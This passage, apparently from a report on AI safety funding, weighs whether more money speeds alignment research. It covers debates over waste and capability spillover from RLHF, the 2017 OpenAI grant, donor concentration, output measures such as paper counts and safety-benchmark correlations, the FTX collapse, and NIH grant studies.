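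The trials suggest that funders have little reason to delay using agents on problems that already have good tests, since agents can work on those cheaply today. Funders who save their money to use agents on open questions later are betting that agents will learn to do this work while there is still time to use them. According to Resolution, AI systems will eventually be able to automate alignment research, but not necessarily before they become misaligned.

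## The view that more money can misdirect the field or speed up capabilities

Some people in the field doubt that more alignment research is always useful, an assumption behind all the views so far. They think large sums can fill the field with work that only looks useful, help companies build more capable models, or tie researchers to the interests of a few donors.

### Funding that rewards the wrong work

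In the 2023 discussion under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a reader asked why so few people were requesting public money for alignment. Wentworth, who had just described the field as short of funds, answered that he would rather have no funding than public funding. When another reader asked him to imagine $100 billion a year, he predicted a large influx of people whose projects were alignment research in name only, and said they would soon make up more than 90 percent of the field.

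Wentworth thinks a field's typical researchers, rather than its best ones, determine which results become popular. In psychology, he says, the best researchers knew enough statistics to recognise weak studies but the typical ones didn't, and many popular findings later failed to replicate. If most alignment researchers did useless work, they would judge grants and train newcomers by standards unrelated to safety. Good researchers would have trouble finding one another, and politicians who consulted an expert would usually get bad advice.

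Wentworth's main example is the "war on cancer". He thinks funding for cancer research could fall to a tenth with little loss of real benefit, and that the share of treatments passing clinical trials would rise to the level of other medical fields. A low pass rate is weak evidence of waste, though, since companies may take more risks with drugs for a deadly disease. Wentworth also says the pass rates don't show that most of the work is useless. He accepts that cancer research has made steady progress, because researchers eventually learn from trials which treatments work. Alignment has no such test, so he expects wasteful funding to do more damage there.

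The reader who had suggested $100 billion replied that 300 perfectly coordinated cancer researchers with no legal or ethical limits would still achieve much less than the real field. Others pointed out that machine learning is large, mostly publicly funded and still progressing, and that private AI safety funders also rely on superficial signs of quality. One mentioned France, which has unusually many permanent public research posts and has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals in mathematics, compared with 15 for the United States. However, mathematicians can check a proof, while even a correct proof in an alignment paper may have no bearing on real AI systems.

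In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 50 do useful work. New funding expands the field to 1,000, and 90 percent of them do useless work. The number doing useful work still doubles, from 50 to 100. Assuming progress is otherwise proportional to that number, it slows only if the expansion makes each useful researcher less than half as productive as before. The two sides disagree about whether growth lowers productivity enough to outweigh the added useful researchers.

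If waste were the only problem, more funding would therefore still speed up progress, but at a much higher price. For progress to slow, the useless work would also have to get in the way of the useful work, and Wentworth was unsure how strong that effect would be. Leaving capabilities aside, he was confident only that the benefit would be at least ten times smaller than simple multiplication suggests. A historian of the field could test the claim that funding slows progress by checking whether the total amount of valuable work, and not just its share of published work, fell as funding grew.

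Large amounts of funding could also speed up progress on the wrong problems. One participant expected less waste in interpretability and other experimental work, where researchers soon learn whether an idea has worked. Wentworth agreed that such work can be useful, but he thinks that if researchers favour it, they will neglect the most dangerous failures, which are the ones people can't foresee. Research agents may add to this problem, since they do much better on tasks that are scored.

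Wentworth objects mainly to politicians who don't understand the subject, and he thought existing private funders chose better. The British Alignment Project is a partial counterexample, since a state body runs it but expert reviewers chose the projects.

### Safety methods that improve products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known alignment method that also made AI systems more useful. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Geoffrey Irving started the OpenAI team that completed the first version for language models in 2019. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

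Christiano (2023) argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that this research helped alignment. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need training based on expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought such training was impractical. Building RLHF, the simple version, also let people study its failures in real systems instead of arguing about them in theory.

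He doubts that RLHF sped up AI development much, because imitating good examples works nearly as well and other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway. His "wild guess" is that his work in those years, including early training of language models, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer (0.3 percent of four years is about four days).

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, which he thought had started a race between Google and Microsoft and added about $10 billion to investment in capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Habryka explained that he was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano then accepted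 that an increase of 2 to 5 percent was plausible, but they still disagreed about how much time had been lost.

| Cause | Christiano: powerful AI arrives earlier by | Habryka: powerful AI arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | a few days | no figure |
| Release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT | no figure | at least 4 to 8 weeks (arithmetic) |

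The last row shows half of Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT, because he attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. His estimate is higher partly because he thought the extra money went more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does.

The evidence for either reading is thin. Christiano had seen only modest differences between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and an earlier one trained on highly rated examples, and other commenters warned that the two might also have differed in their training data. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. He took this as a sign that companies needed RLHF, but he relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used it.

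Another commenter argued that alignment researchers achieved nothing if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has its own effects, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. If a competitor would have developed RLHF a year later, alignment researchers gained a year's use of it, and AI companies gained at most the same. Christiano also concedes that debate and similar methods needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Alignment researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others for a while and lost little.

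Spillover of this kind would give researchers less time before superintelligence arrives, rather than slow their work, so the evidence to look for is in the pace of capabilities. The earlier formula, T√N, gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff. If superintelligence is five years away, losing four weeks cancels out the benefit of 3 percent more researchers, and losing 16 weeks cancels out the benefit of about 14 percent more. On Habryka's high estimate for ChatGPT, a safety method with the same side effect would still be worthwhile if it helped alignment more than enlarging the field by 14 percent.

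That calculation treats all weeks as equally valuable. Christiano thinks the lost weeks mattered less because few people were working on safety in 2018. He also expects that holding back useful methods would lead to more sudden progress later, when companies discovered what their models could do.

RLHF may be unusual among safety techniques in how much it advanced capabilities. Christiano expects safety research to account for little of total capability progress, because safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed it up. Benchmark studies that separate safety gains from capability gains can partly test this, and publication rules might limit how much safety research advances capabilities.

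### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Funders can also speed up capabilities by paying an AI developer directly. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) reports that this was more than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined.

According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the main benefit of the grant would come from a partnership with OpenAI, although the funder also expected the money itself to do some good. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and encourage alignment research. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far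 more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

Hoffman thought the main benefit to OpenAI was approval from a funder known for its concern about AI risk. But the $10 million a year also equaled nearly a third of the roughly $32 million OpenAI spent in 2017.

The grant's defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. In the discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reread messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant. The commenter thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner, then raised more and created its for-profit company before 2019. If so, the grant may have delayed OpenAI in turning to commercial investors.

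A critic in that discussion compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough. If OpenAI had no other money, the $30 million grant would give it a 26 percent chance of at least one breakthrough. If it already had $100 million, the grant would raise its chance from 63 to 73 percent. If it could draw on the full $1 billion that its first backers had offered, the grant would make almost no difference. A board member of Vicarious, another AI lab, rejected the comparison because Vicarious's investors had kept paying for smaller steps and a good story.

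Karnofsky later left the board because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped start Anthropic. In November 2023 the board, which included the former Open Philanthropy analyst Helen Toner, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days and Toner lost her seat. Critics of the grant conclude that it bought little control, gave OpenAI credibility and encouraged people worried about AI risk to work there. One defender replied that if the dismissal had lasted, as it might have, few people would call the board seat useless. Another still thinks $30 million was a reasonable price and that the real mistake was losing the seat.

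The grant therefore left alignment researchers with less time if OpenAI could not have replaced the money, and it sped up alignment research if Karnofsky persuaded OpenAI to do more of it. OpenAI's internal budgets and staffing plans from those years could help show whether either condition held.

### Dependence on a few donors

Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and the field still depends on a small group of donors.

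Coefficient accounted for about 73 percent of the digest's funding total for 2025, and its expected commitments make up about 55 percent of the 2026 total. Some funders that appear separate also depend on it. In the 2023 discussion, commenters' estimates of Open Philanthropy's share of the Long-Term Future Fund's money ranged from 40 percent to two thirds, though one of them thought the fund chose its grants fairly independently.

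A representative of FAR.AI complained in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* of "a serious lack of diversity in funding". They thought Open Philanthropy used its power carefully and gave exit grants to organisations it stopped supporting, but they called the situation unhealthy and wanted new funders to enter the field.

Changes in one donor's priorities can affect whole areas of work. By early 2025 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had stopped funding several categories, including organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and research on whether AI systems might be sentient. Coefficient has asked for more independent funders to support work it can't. It estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are usually two to five times as cost-effective as additional AI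 safety spending by Good Ventures.

Diminishing returns are another reason to want several independent funders. Suppose 100 researchers could work on four directions, only one of which will succeed, and progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers (λ = 0.5). If they spread out evenly, 25 people work on the right direction and produce 5 units of progress. If one funder puts all 100 on a single direction, they produce 10 units if it is the right one and none otherwise. Concentrating them therefore produces more progress on average only if the funder has a better than 50% chance of choosing correctly.

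Donors with shares in AI companies have a further conflict of interest. A study that supported strict limits on frontier development could lower the value of their shares, and with it the amount they can give. Some critics expect Anthropic's shareholders to favour technical research that assumes alignment is solvable and that better models help solve it. They fear that campaigns for a pause, or research questioning those assumptions, will not be funded. One person who wants more independent grantmakers agreed that most of the money would probably go to technical work. She still thought alignment research was worth funding, but urged donors to put additional money into political advocacy instead.

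Press coverage of Anthropic's listing raises similar doubts about the company. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic is losing allies who helped build it. Critics in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) expect the listing to test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. Amodei said at the market debut that Anthropic had been obsessed with safety from the start. None of this shows how shareholders will donate.

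One safeguard is to have someone other than the donor choose the projects. The Alignment Project takes money from OpenAI, Anthropic and, according to UK AISI, Amazon Web Services, but a government institute ran the selection. This protects the choice among applications from the donors' influence, but researchers who hope for company funding or a company job may still avoid proposing certain projects.

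Dependence on donors would mostly speed up progress on the questions they prefer, so counting papers or researchers would not detect it. A better test would compare what researchers propose to company-backed funds with what they propose to independent ones, or track a topic after its main funder leaves. Dependence would slow research overall if a large donor suddenly withdrew. Without Coefficient, total funding in 2026 would be about 55 percent lower. If the number of researchers fell by the same proportion and λ were 0.5, yearly progress would fall by about a third.

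## Whether alignment output has followed funding so far

Alignment funding and alignment research have both grown a great deal since 2019, but that doesn't show how much of the research resulted from the funding. There is no agreed unit of progress, so the answer depends on how output is measured, and each obvious measure leaves out something important.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
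|---|---|---|
| Papers | The volume of published work | Work that companies keep private, and whether a paper matters |
| Citations | Attention from other researchers | Recent work, and good work on unfashionable questions |
| Researchers | The labour available | What the researchers achieve |
| Methods that developers adopt | Practical use | Methods for future systems; developers may also adopt a method for commercial reasons, as with RLHF |
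| Scores on safety tests | The behaviour of real models | Behaviour outside the test; scores may also rise because models are more capable |
| Expert judgement | Quality and importance | Experts disagree, and some judge work they funded or favour |
| Reduction in risk | The purpose of the research | Nobody can observe it directly |

Most funders want to reduce risk, and the other measures are useful mainly as signs of whether risk has fallen. The most data is available on papers and test scores.

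### Counting papers

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety released between 2018 and 2023. Output grew 312 percent over that period, or about 33 percent a year, but safety still made up only about 2 percent of AI research. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found the same share for 2017 to 2022. Safety research therefore grew at roughly the same pace as AI research in general, though its share could have changed somewhat, since the 2 percent figure is rounded.

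ETO defines AI safety very broadly, including topics such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias, so much of the work it counts isn't alignment research. The count leaves out unpublished research and articles that appeared only in Chinese. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, but that may only mean the topic is popular. The data stop in 2023, before the largest increases in funding.

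A newer and narrower count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, with separate categories for fairness and general reliability. Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, although the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

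The study also searched the safety papers for links to any organisation, training programme or funder on a list of safety groups. Such links appeared in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 that could be checked from 2026. Papers without a link rose from 4 to 804, about 85 percent of the growth. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers across all years, about 5 percent of the total.

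This suggests that grants did not directly pay for most of the growth in conference papers. They may have helped indirectly, for example by training people who later published at universities or by making the subject respectable. An estimated 10 percent of affiliations are missing from the data, too few to change the result.

Conference papers also leave out much of the work that grants pay for, because many safety groups publish reports, preprints and blog posts instead. For example, only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers are about AI control, Redwood Research's speciality, so counting conference papers makes that field look smaller than it is.

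### Safety tests that measure capability

Test scores are a limited measure of progress because a higher score doesn't reliably mean that someone has made models safer. In *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety tests measure anything apart from general capability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The scores form a matrix B with a row for each model and a column for each test, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then finds PC₁, the weighting of the tests that best separates the models. Each model's capability score is:

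capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models. The team then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. The correlation is 100 percent if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so a safety test that correlates with capability that strongly measures little that a capability test doesn't.

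| Safety test | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
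| Human jailbreaks | Resists attackers' disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability. The choice of formula can also affect how closely a test is tied to capability. For example, two common formulas measure whether a model's confidence is justified. The Brier score, which also gives credit for correct answers, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across language models. The other, which measures only the error in confidence, had a 20.1 percent correlation.

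If companies train larger models while donors increase their giving, scores on tests like TruthfulQA will rise along with funding even if the grants achieve nothing. Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. Wentworth similarly fears that large sums would attract projects that are alignment research in name only.

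A high correlation does not show that a safety method is useless. Researchers can test a method by comparing the same model with and without it, which avoids differences in capability between models. Ren and colleagues accept this but think that people tend to abandon such comparisons once a test becomes popular. Their analysis left out interpretability, which had no established tests. They also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, a claim that goes well beyond what the scores of 2024 models can support.

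Later work suggests that the link with capability varies a lot. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one test, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The models' scores on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.71 with their accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records they labelled correctly.

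R-Judge's headline score, called F1, is also easy to game. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe scores:

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation among 18 models was 0.02. Comparisons based on a few models are therefore weak evidence about the field's progress.

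More capable models are hardly safer on some recent tests. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, finds that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability by much more than general capability gains would predict. This is some evidence that safety work has effects of its own, but it doesn't show that funding sped up the work.

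*Safetywashing* audits safety tests, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies a similar audit to academic claims about what AI systems can do.

### A dataset of money and research attention

A July 2026 post on LessWrong presented a dataset for comparing funding with research output. It contains 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, publications and the founding of organisations. The events involve 129 people or organisations and 18 research directions, and each entry has a primary source and a confidence rating. The author measured research attention separately, by searching preprints for terms linked to 23 directions.

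A combined search, counting each paper once, found 351 safety preprints in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, an increase of about 82 percent a year. Technical headcount at safety organisations grew by about 21 percent a year. The gap fits the conference data, in which most of the new papers came from outside those organisations.

The author concludes that money and attention almost never arrive together, and that one often follows the other by years. Interpretability is the most extreme case. It had 69 preprints in 2021 and 657 in 2025, but the dataset contains only about $1.04 million in grants for it. The author compares directions with this ratio:

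ratio = papers ÷ (field's average papers per dollar × grants to the direction)

Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as expected from its grants. Governance has fewer papers than expected, as does scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot fully check.

Interpretability would match the field's average if it had received about $38 million instead of $1 million. Company spending could easily account for the difference, because the dataset counts AI companies' papers towards attention but has no figures for what they spend on their own safety research. Several of the interpretability landmarks it lists came from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. As a hypothetical example, 40 company researchers costing $500,000 a year each would close the gap in two years. The mismatch may therefore reflect gaps in the funding data more than how research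 responds to money.

Other money is missing from the comparison too:

- The interpretability start-up Goodfire raised $50 million from investors. The author records this separately because investors expect a return, but it exceeds the whole gap.
- Field-building received $326 million of the $680 million in grants that the author assigned to a direction. Some of the people it trained went on to publish on interpretability.
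- The dataset lists $764 million in grants under only 79 entries, some of which are a funder's total for a year. Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund alone made 188 AI safety grants in 2022.

Even if grants caused every paper, the two would appear at different times, because some entries record a multi-year budget, such as Canada's C$50 million over five years, on the date it was announced, and research takes time after the money arrives.

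The author warns that the preprint counts are only a proxy, and that much of the apparent growth in individual directions comes from wider search terms. The number of events reflects how thoroughly the author searched each period. The author also mixes government budgets with private grants, doesn't list recipients in a separate column, and describes the causal explanations as interpretation.

Counting AI companies' papers may overstate the share of their research that concerns safety. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* argued that the leading companies often publish safety work but rarely publish work that improves their best models.

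Calculating the elasticity from these series gives absurd results, since it would imply that cutting the largest donor's grants by two thirds increased research output sixfold. The dataset's total for technical safety grants from that donor, Open Philanthropy, fell from $81.7 million in 2021 to about $28 million in 2024, while the number of safety preprints rose from 351 to 2,191.

The 2024 total uses a different counting method, and other totals for that year are much higher. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives $111.2 million for the whole field, while Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for its own grants alone, using a broader definition. Until funders count money the same way, dividing papers by dollars won't give a useful value for λ.

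### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A sudden loss of money for reasons unrelated to the research should be better evidence of how funding affects output than a trend is. The bankruptcy of FTX in November 2022 looks like a natural experiment of this kind.

The Future Fund, FTX's fund for improving humanity's long-term prospects, opened in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year. It granted around $100 million across all causes, according to the EA Forum's entry *Future Fund*. The LessWrong dataset lists $18.7 million in named AI safety grants from February to August 2022 and cites an estimate of $32 million. At that rate, the fund would have granted $37 million to $64 million over a full year. Open Philanthropy gave $81.7 million to technical safety in 2021, its largest year in the dataset.

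Press reports gave much larger sums. According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations, but $500 million of that went to Anthropic. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts funding several hundred million dollars a year below what people had expected a year earlier, though this figure is not limited to AI safety.

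Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's staff resigned on 10 November and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to. Slashdot's *Will FTX's Collapse Strand Scientists?* quotes a legal manager at Open Philanthropy who predicted that anyone paid after 11 August would be asked to return the money through the bankruptcy process. In April 2023, PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* reported that some academics had not received what the fund had promised them.

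Some of the people affected changed careers or had to plan for it. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for career transitions among Future Fund grantees, in addition to its support for organisations. By contrast, Redwood Research, a larger group, set out its research programme on AI control by 2023, even though its grants from Open Philanthropy fell from $10.7 million in 2022 to $5.3 million in 2023. It had received $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022 and may have drawn on money left over from earlier grants.

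Output across the field rose after FTX collapsed, from 427 safety preprints in 2022 to 890 in 2023. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, and the sudden interest in language models probably drew in many new researchers. Comparing the years before and after therefore can't separate the effects of the two events.

The loss also did not fall on groups at random. Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire* reports that Our World in Data and the research organisation MITRE had turned down Future Fund money. Groups that could afford to refuse a grant may have differed from those that accepted one in ways that also affected their later output.

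No formal study of how the collapse affected alignment research seems to exist. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, offer a model for one. They used a method called difference-in-differences to study what happened to laboratory staff when US government grants arrived late. Applied to FTX, the method would give:

effect = (change in output at groups that lost FTX money) − (change in output at similar groups that did not)

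In a hypothetical example, if the affected groups went from 100 papers a year to 150 while the other groups went from 100 to 180, the estimated loss would be 30 papers a year. Subtracting the other groups' growth would remove the effect of ChatGPT if it helped both sets of groups equally.

The other groups weren't fully protected from the collapse, however, because Open Philanthropy raised its funding standard for everyone afterwards. If groups that had never received FTX money also lost funding, the estimate would be too small. If they instead hired researchers from the affected groups, some of the 30 papers would have been written elsewhere rather than lost, and the estimate would exaggerate the loss to the field. Replacement grants further complicate the estimate. A study would need each group's full income, staff and output, which the LessWrong dataset does not track.

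### Separating cause from effect

Even with complete records, it would be hard to tell whether funding increased research output. When grants and papers rise together, the grants may have produced the papers, or promising early results may have persuaded donors to give. More capable AI models can also increase both, by making the risks seem more urgent and giving researchers better systems to study.

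An example with invented numbers shows how large the error could be. Suppose λ for funding is really 0.3, so 20 percent more money produces 6 percent more papers. Suppose also that one research direction is more promising than another, and that this alone brings it 10 percent more papers and attracts 20 percent more money. That direction will have about 16 percent more papers. Someone who compares only papers and money will calculate an elasticity of 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8, and greatly overestimate what an extra grant would achieve.

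The order in which funding and papers appeared is limited evidence of whether funding caused the output, because donors can fund a direction before its papers appear when they correctly expect it to do well. In the dataset, almost all the itemised grants for evaluations date from 2024 and 2025, after groups such as METR and Apollo Research had started work. That is consistent with donors responding to results, but the dataset omits company and field-building money, which could have supported evaluations earlier.

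A better study would compare applicants whose review scores fell just above a grant programme's funding cut-off with those whose scores fell just below it. The two groups should be about equally promising, so a sudden difference in later output at the cut-off is probably due to the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and have used it to study grants in medicine.

effect at the cut-off = average output just above − average output just below

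Some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere. Suppose all applicants just above the cut-off receive a grant, and 30 percent of those just below receive one from other funders. If the first group publishes 1.4 more useful papers per applicant than the second, the estimated effect of a grant is 1.4 ÷ 0.7, or 2 papers. Dividing by 0.7 accounts for the 70-percentage-point gap between the shares of the two groups that were funded.

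The Alignment Project funded 60 proposals and shortlisted another 41 that received nothing. Comparing the two groups could be a starting point, but the sample would be too small by itself. If 20 applicants on each side of the funding cutoff were close enough to compare, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large. With 200 on each side, they would have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. To reach that sample size, several funders would need to share their scores and decisions, including those for rejected applicants.

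The choice of output measure matters as much here as in the other studies. Counting papers would favor applicants who split their work into more publications. Instead, experts could judge a sample of each applicant's work without knowing who received a grant, and the researchers could check which methods developers adopted. The researchers should choose these measures before they see the results.

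Reviewers could still bias the comparison by adjusting scores to get their favourites above the cut-off. A funder could prevent this by choosing at random among applicants near the cut-off. This would do little to lower the quality of the funded proposals if reviewers could hardly tell them apart.

The result would apply to the next grants a programme could make with more money, so it would help a donor considering a modest increase. It would be less useful for predicting the effects of tripling the budget, which would fund much weaker applications and might raise pay. It could also overstate the benefit to the field if someone else would have done the same research anyway.

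### Forecasts that depend on funding

Forecasts could give donors a rough answer before such a study finishes. Two likely sources are Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and successful forecasters. Neither seems to have published a forecast of how safety progress would vary with funding.

Forecasters could be asked how likely independent teams are to find, by the end of 2029, at least 90 percent of the goals that other researchers have hidden in test models, first if philanthropic AI safety funding exceeds $3 billion in 2027, and then if it stays below $1 billion. If they answered 50 and 40 percent, the difference of 10 percentage points would not necessarily be the effect of the extra money. Donors might give that much because of a serious AI accident, which would also make companies work harder on safety,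 and the forecasts would then include the effect of the accident.

A funder could choose at random between two comparable research programmes, so that funding would not be linked to other events, and ask for forecasts of each programme's results with and without the grant. Judges could later check the forecasts against what happened, but only for the option that the draw selected.

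## What funding did to the pace of research in other fields

Nobody has measured how funding affects alignment research, but economists have measured its effect on medical research, where the records go back decades. Most of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Panels of scientists score each application to the NIH, and each of its institutes then funds applications in order of score until its budget runs out. Economists can therefore compare applicants on either side of the cut-off, and a future study of alignment grants could do the same.

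### What one grant adds

*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied every application for the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. A grant was worth about $1.7 million. Winning one led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent, which implies that unsuccessful applicants still published about 14 papers on average.

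Jacob and Lefgren think many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere, which would help explain the high price of $1.7 million per paper. If so, they were comparing researchers who had NIH money with researchers who had other money. Their result would then measure what a scientist loses by missing one grant in a field with many funders, rather than what medicine would lose if the NIH had less to give.

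Alignment has fewer funders than medicine, and Coefficient Giving expected to provide more than half of the field's philanthropic funding in 2026. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down has fewer other funders to apply to, so a grant probably makes more difference in alignment than in medicine, though a rejected applicant may be able to do similar work at an AI company.

Larger grants to the same researcher may also add little. *Big Science vs. Little Science*, an analysis of Canadian scientists, finds that those with larger grants had more impact, but that funding explained at most 28 percent of the differences in impact. It also cites an observation that the productivity of NIH-funded researchers levelled off above $700,000 a year in funding. These are correlations, and better scientists may win larger grants, which would make money look more effective than it is. Both findings concern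 money per lead researcher, so they are more a reason for caution about enlarging existing teams than about funding new ones.

### What more money adds to a whole area

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied research areas instead of individual scientists. It defined an area by disease, scientific approach and year, such as work on cell signalling in cancer in 1990. It then looked for company patents that cited NIH-funded papers or closely related ones, no matter how much later the patents came or which disease they addressed.

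The NIH may give more to areas that are already promising, so the team needed differences in funding that were due to luck. If ten applications from one area all score close to the funding cutoff, about five should receive grants by chance. If seven do, the area gets two extra grants, worth about $3.2 million at the average grant size of $1.6 million, for reasons that have little to do with its promise.

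An additional $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more company patents. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from roughly zero to 5.4. It corresponds to an elasticity of 0.44, so 10 percent more funding produced 4.4 percent more patents. Most of the team's other elasticity estimates lie between about 0.5 and 0.9. This one is lower partly because it measures the effect of unexpected money, which only reaches people who have already applied and can't attract scientists who move into an area because they expect funding there.

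The 0.44 figure is close to the 0.5 assumed in the open letter on government alignment spending, but it relates patents to money, while the letter's figure relates progress to researchers. Patents are also a rough measure of medical progress. Using a stock-market estimate of $11.2 million per patent, Azoulay and colleagues value the gain from $10 million of funding at about $30 million, which they regard as an upper bound.

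Much of the benefit appeared outside the funded area. The estimates were 1.4 additional patents for the disease the grant was meant for and 2.2 for other diseases. These figures were estimated separately, so they don't add up to the overall estimate of 2.7. If alignment works similarly, a funder who judges a research direction only by its own results will miss about half of what the money achieved.

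The benefits also took a long time to arrive. Only 20 percent of grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 produced research relevant to a patent within ten years, compared with almost 40 percent of grants from 1991 to 1995. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5 percent of grants had led to research cited in a patent for an approved drug. Benefits that arrive this late would be useless to a field that may have only a few years. Alignment should be faster, because an AI company can try a new training method without clinical trials. Reinforcement learning from human feedback took about five years to go from the first work at OpenAI to ChatGPT.

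Azoulay and colleagues found no significant relationship between a grant's rank and its later publications or patents among 8,704 funded grants close to the funding line. A modest increase in the NIH budget would therefore have paid for projects about as good as the weakest ones it already funded. The test did not cover applications far below the line, which a tripled budget would reach.

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examined the economy-wide effects of all significant postwar changes in the research budgets of five large US agencies. It found that increases in nondefence budgets led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity.

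### Why a grant can look weak when funding works

These results are compatible because a grant's effect on its recipient's output differs from the effect of more total funding on a field's output. Suppose each grant pays for five papers, and a researcher who is turned down finds the same amount elsewhere four times out of five. On average, unsuccessful applicants still write four of the five papers, so comparing applicants just above and below the funding cut-off shows a gain of only one paper per grant. But the money they found elsewhere is no longer available to other people. If the field's total funding grows by one grant, the field produces five more papers.

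Spillovers further widen the gap between the measured effect of a grant and the effect of a field's whole budget. If one laboratory's discovery helps its competitors, both grant winners and unsuccessful applicants benefit, and comparing the two groups does not capture that benefit. Growth in a field's budget can also persuade people to train in that field, which no single grant does.

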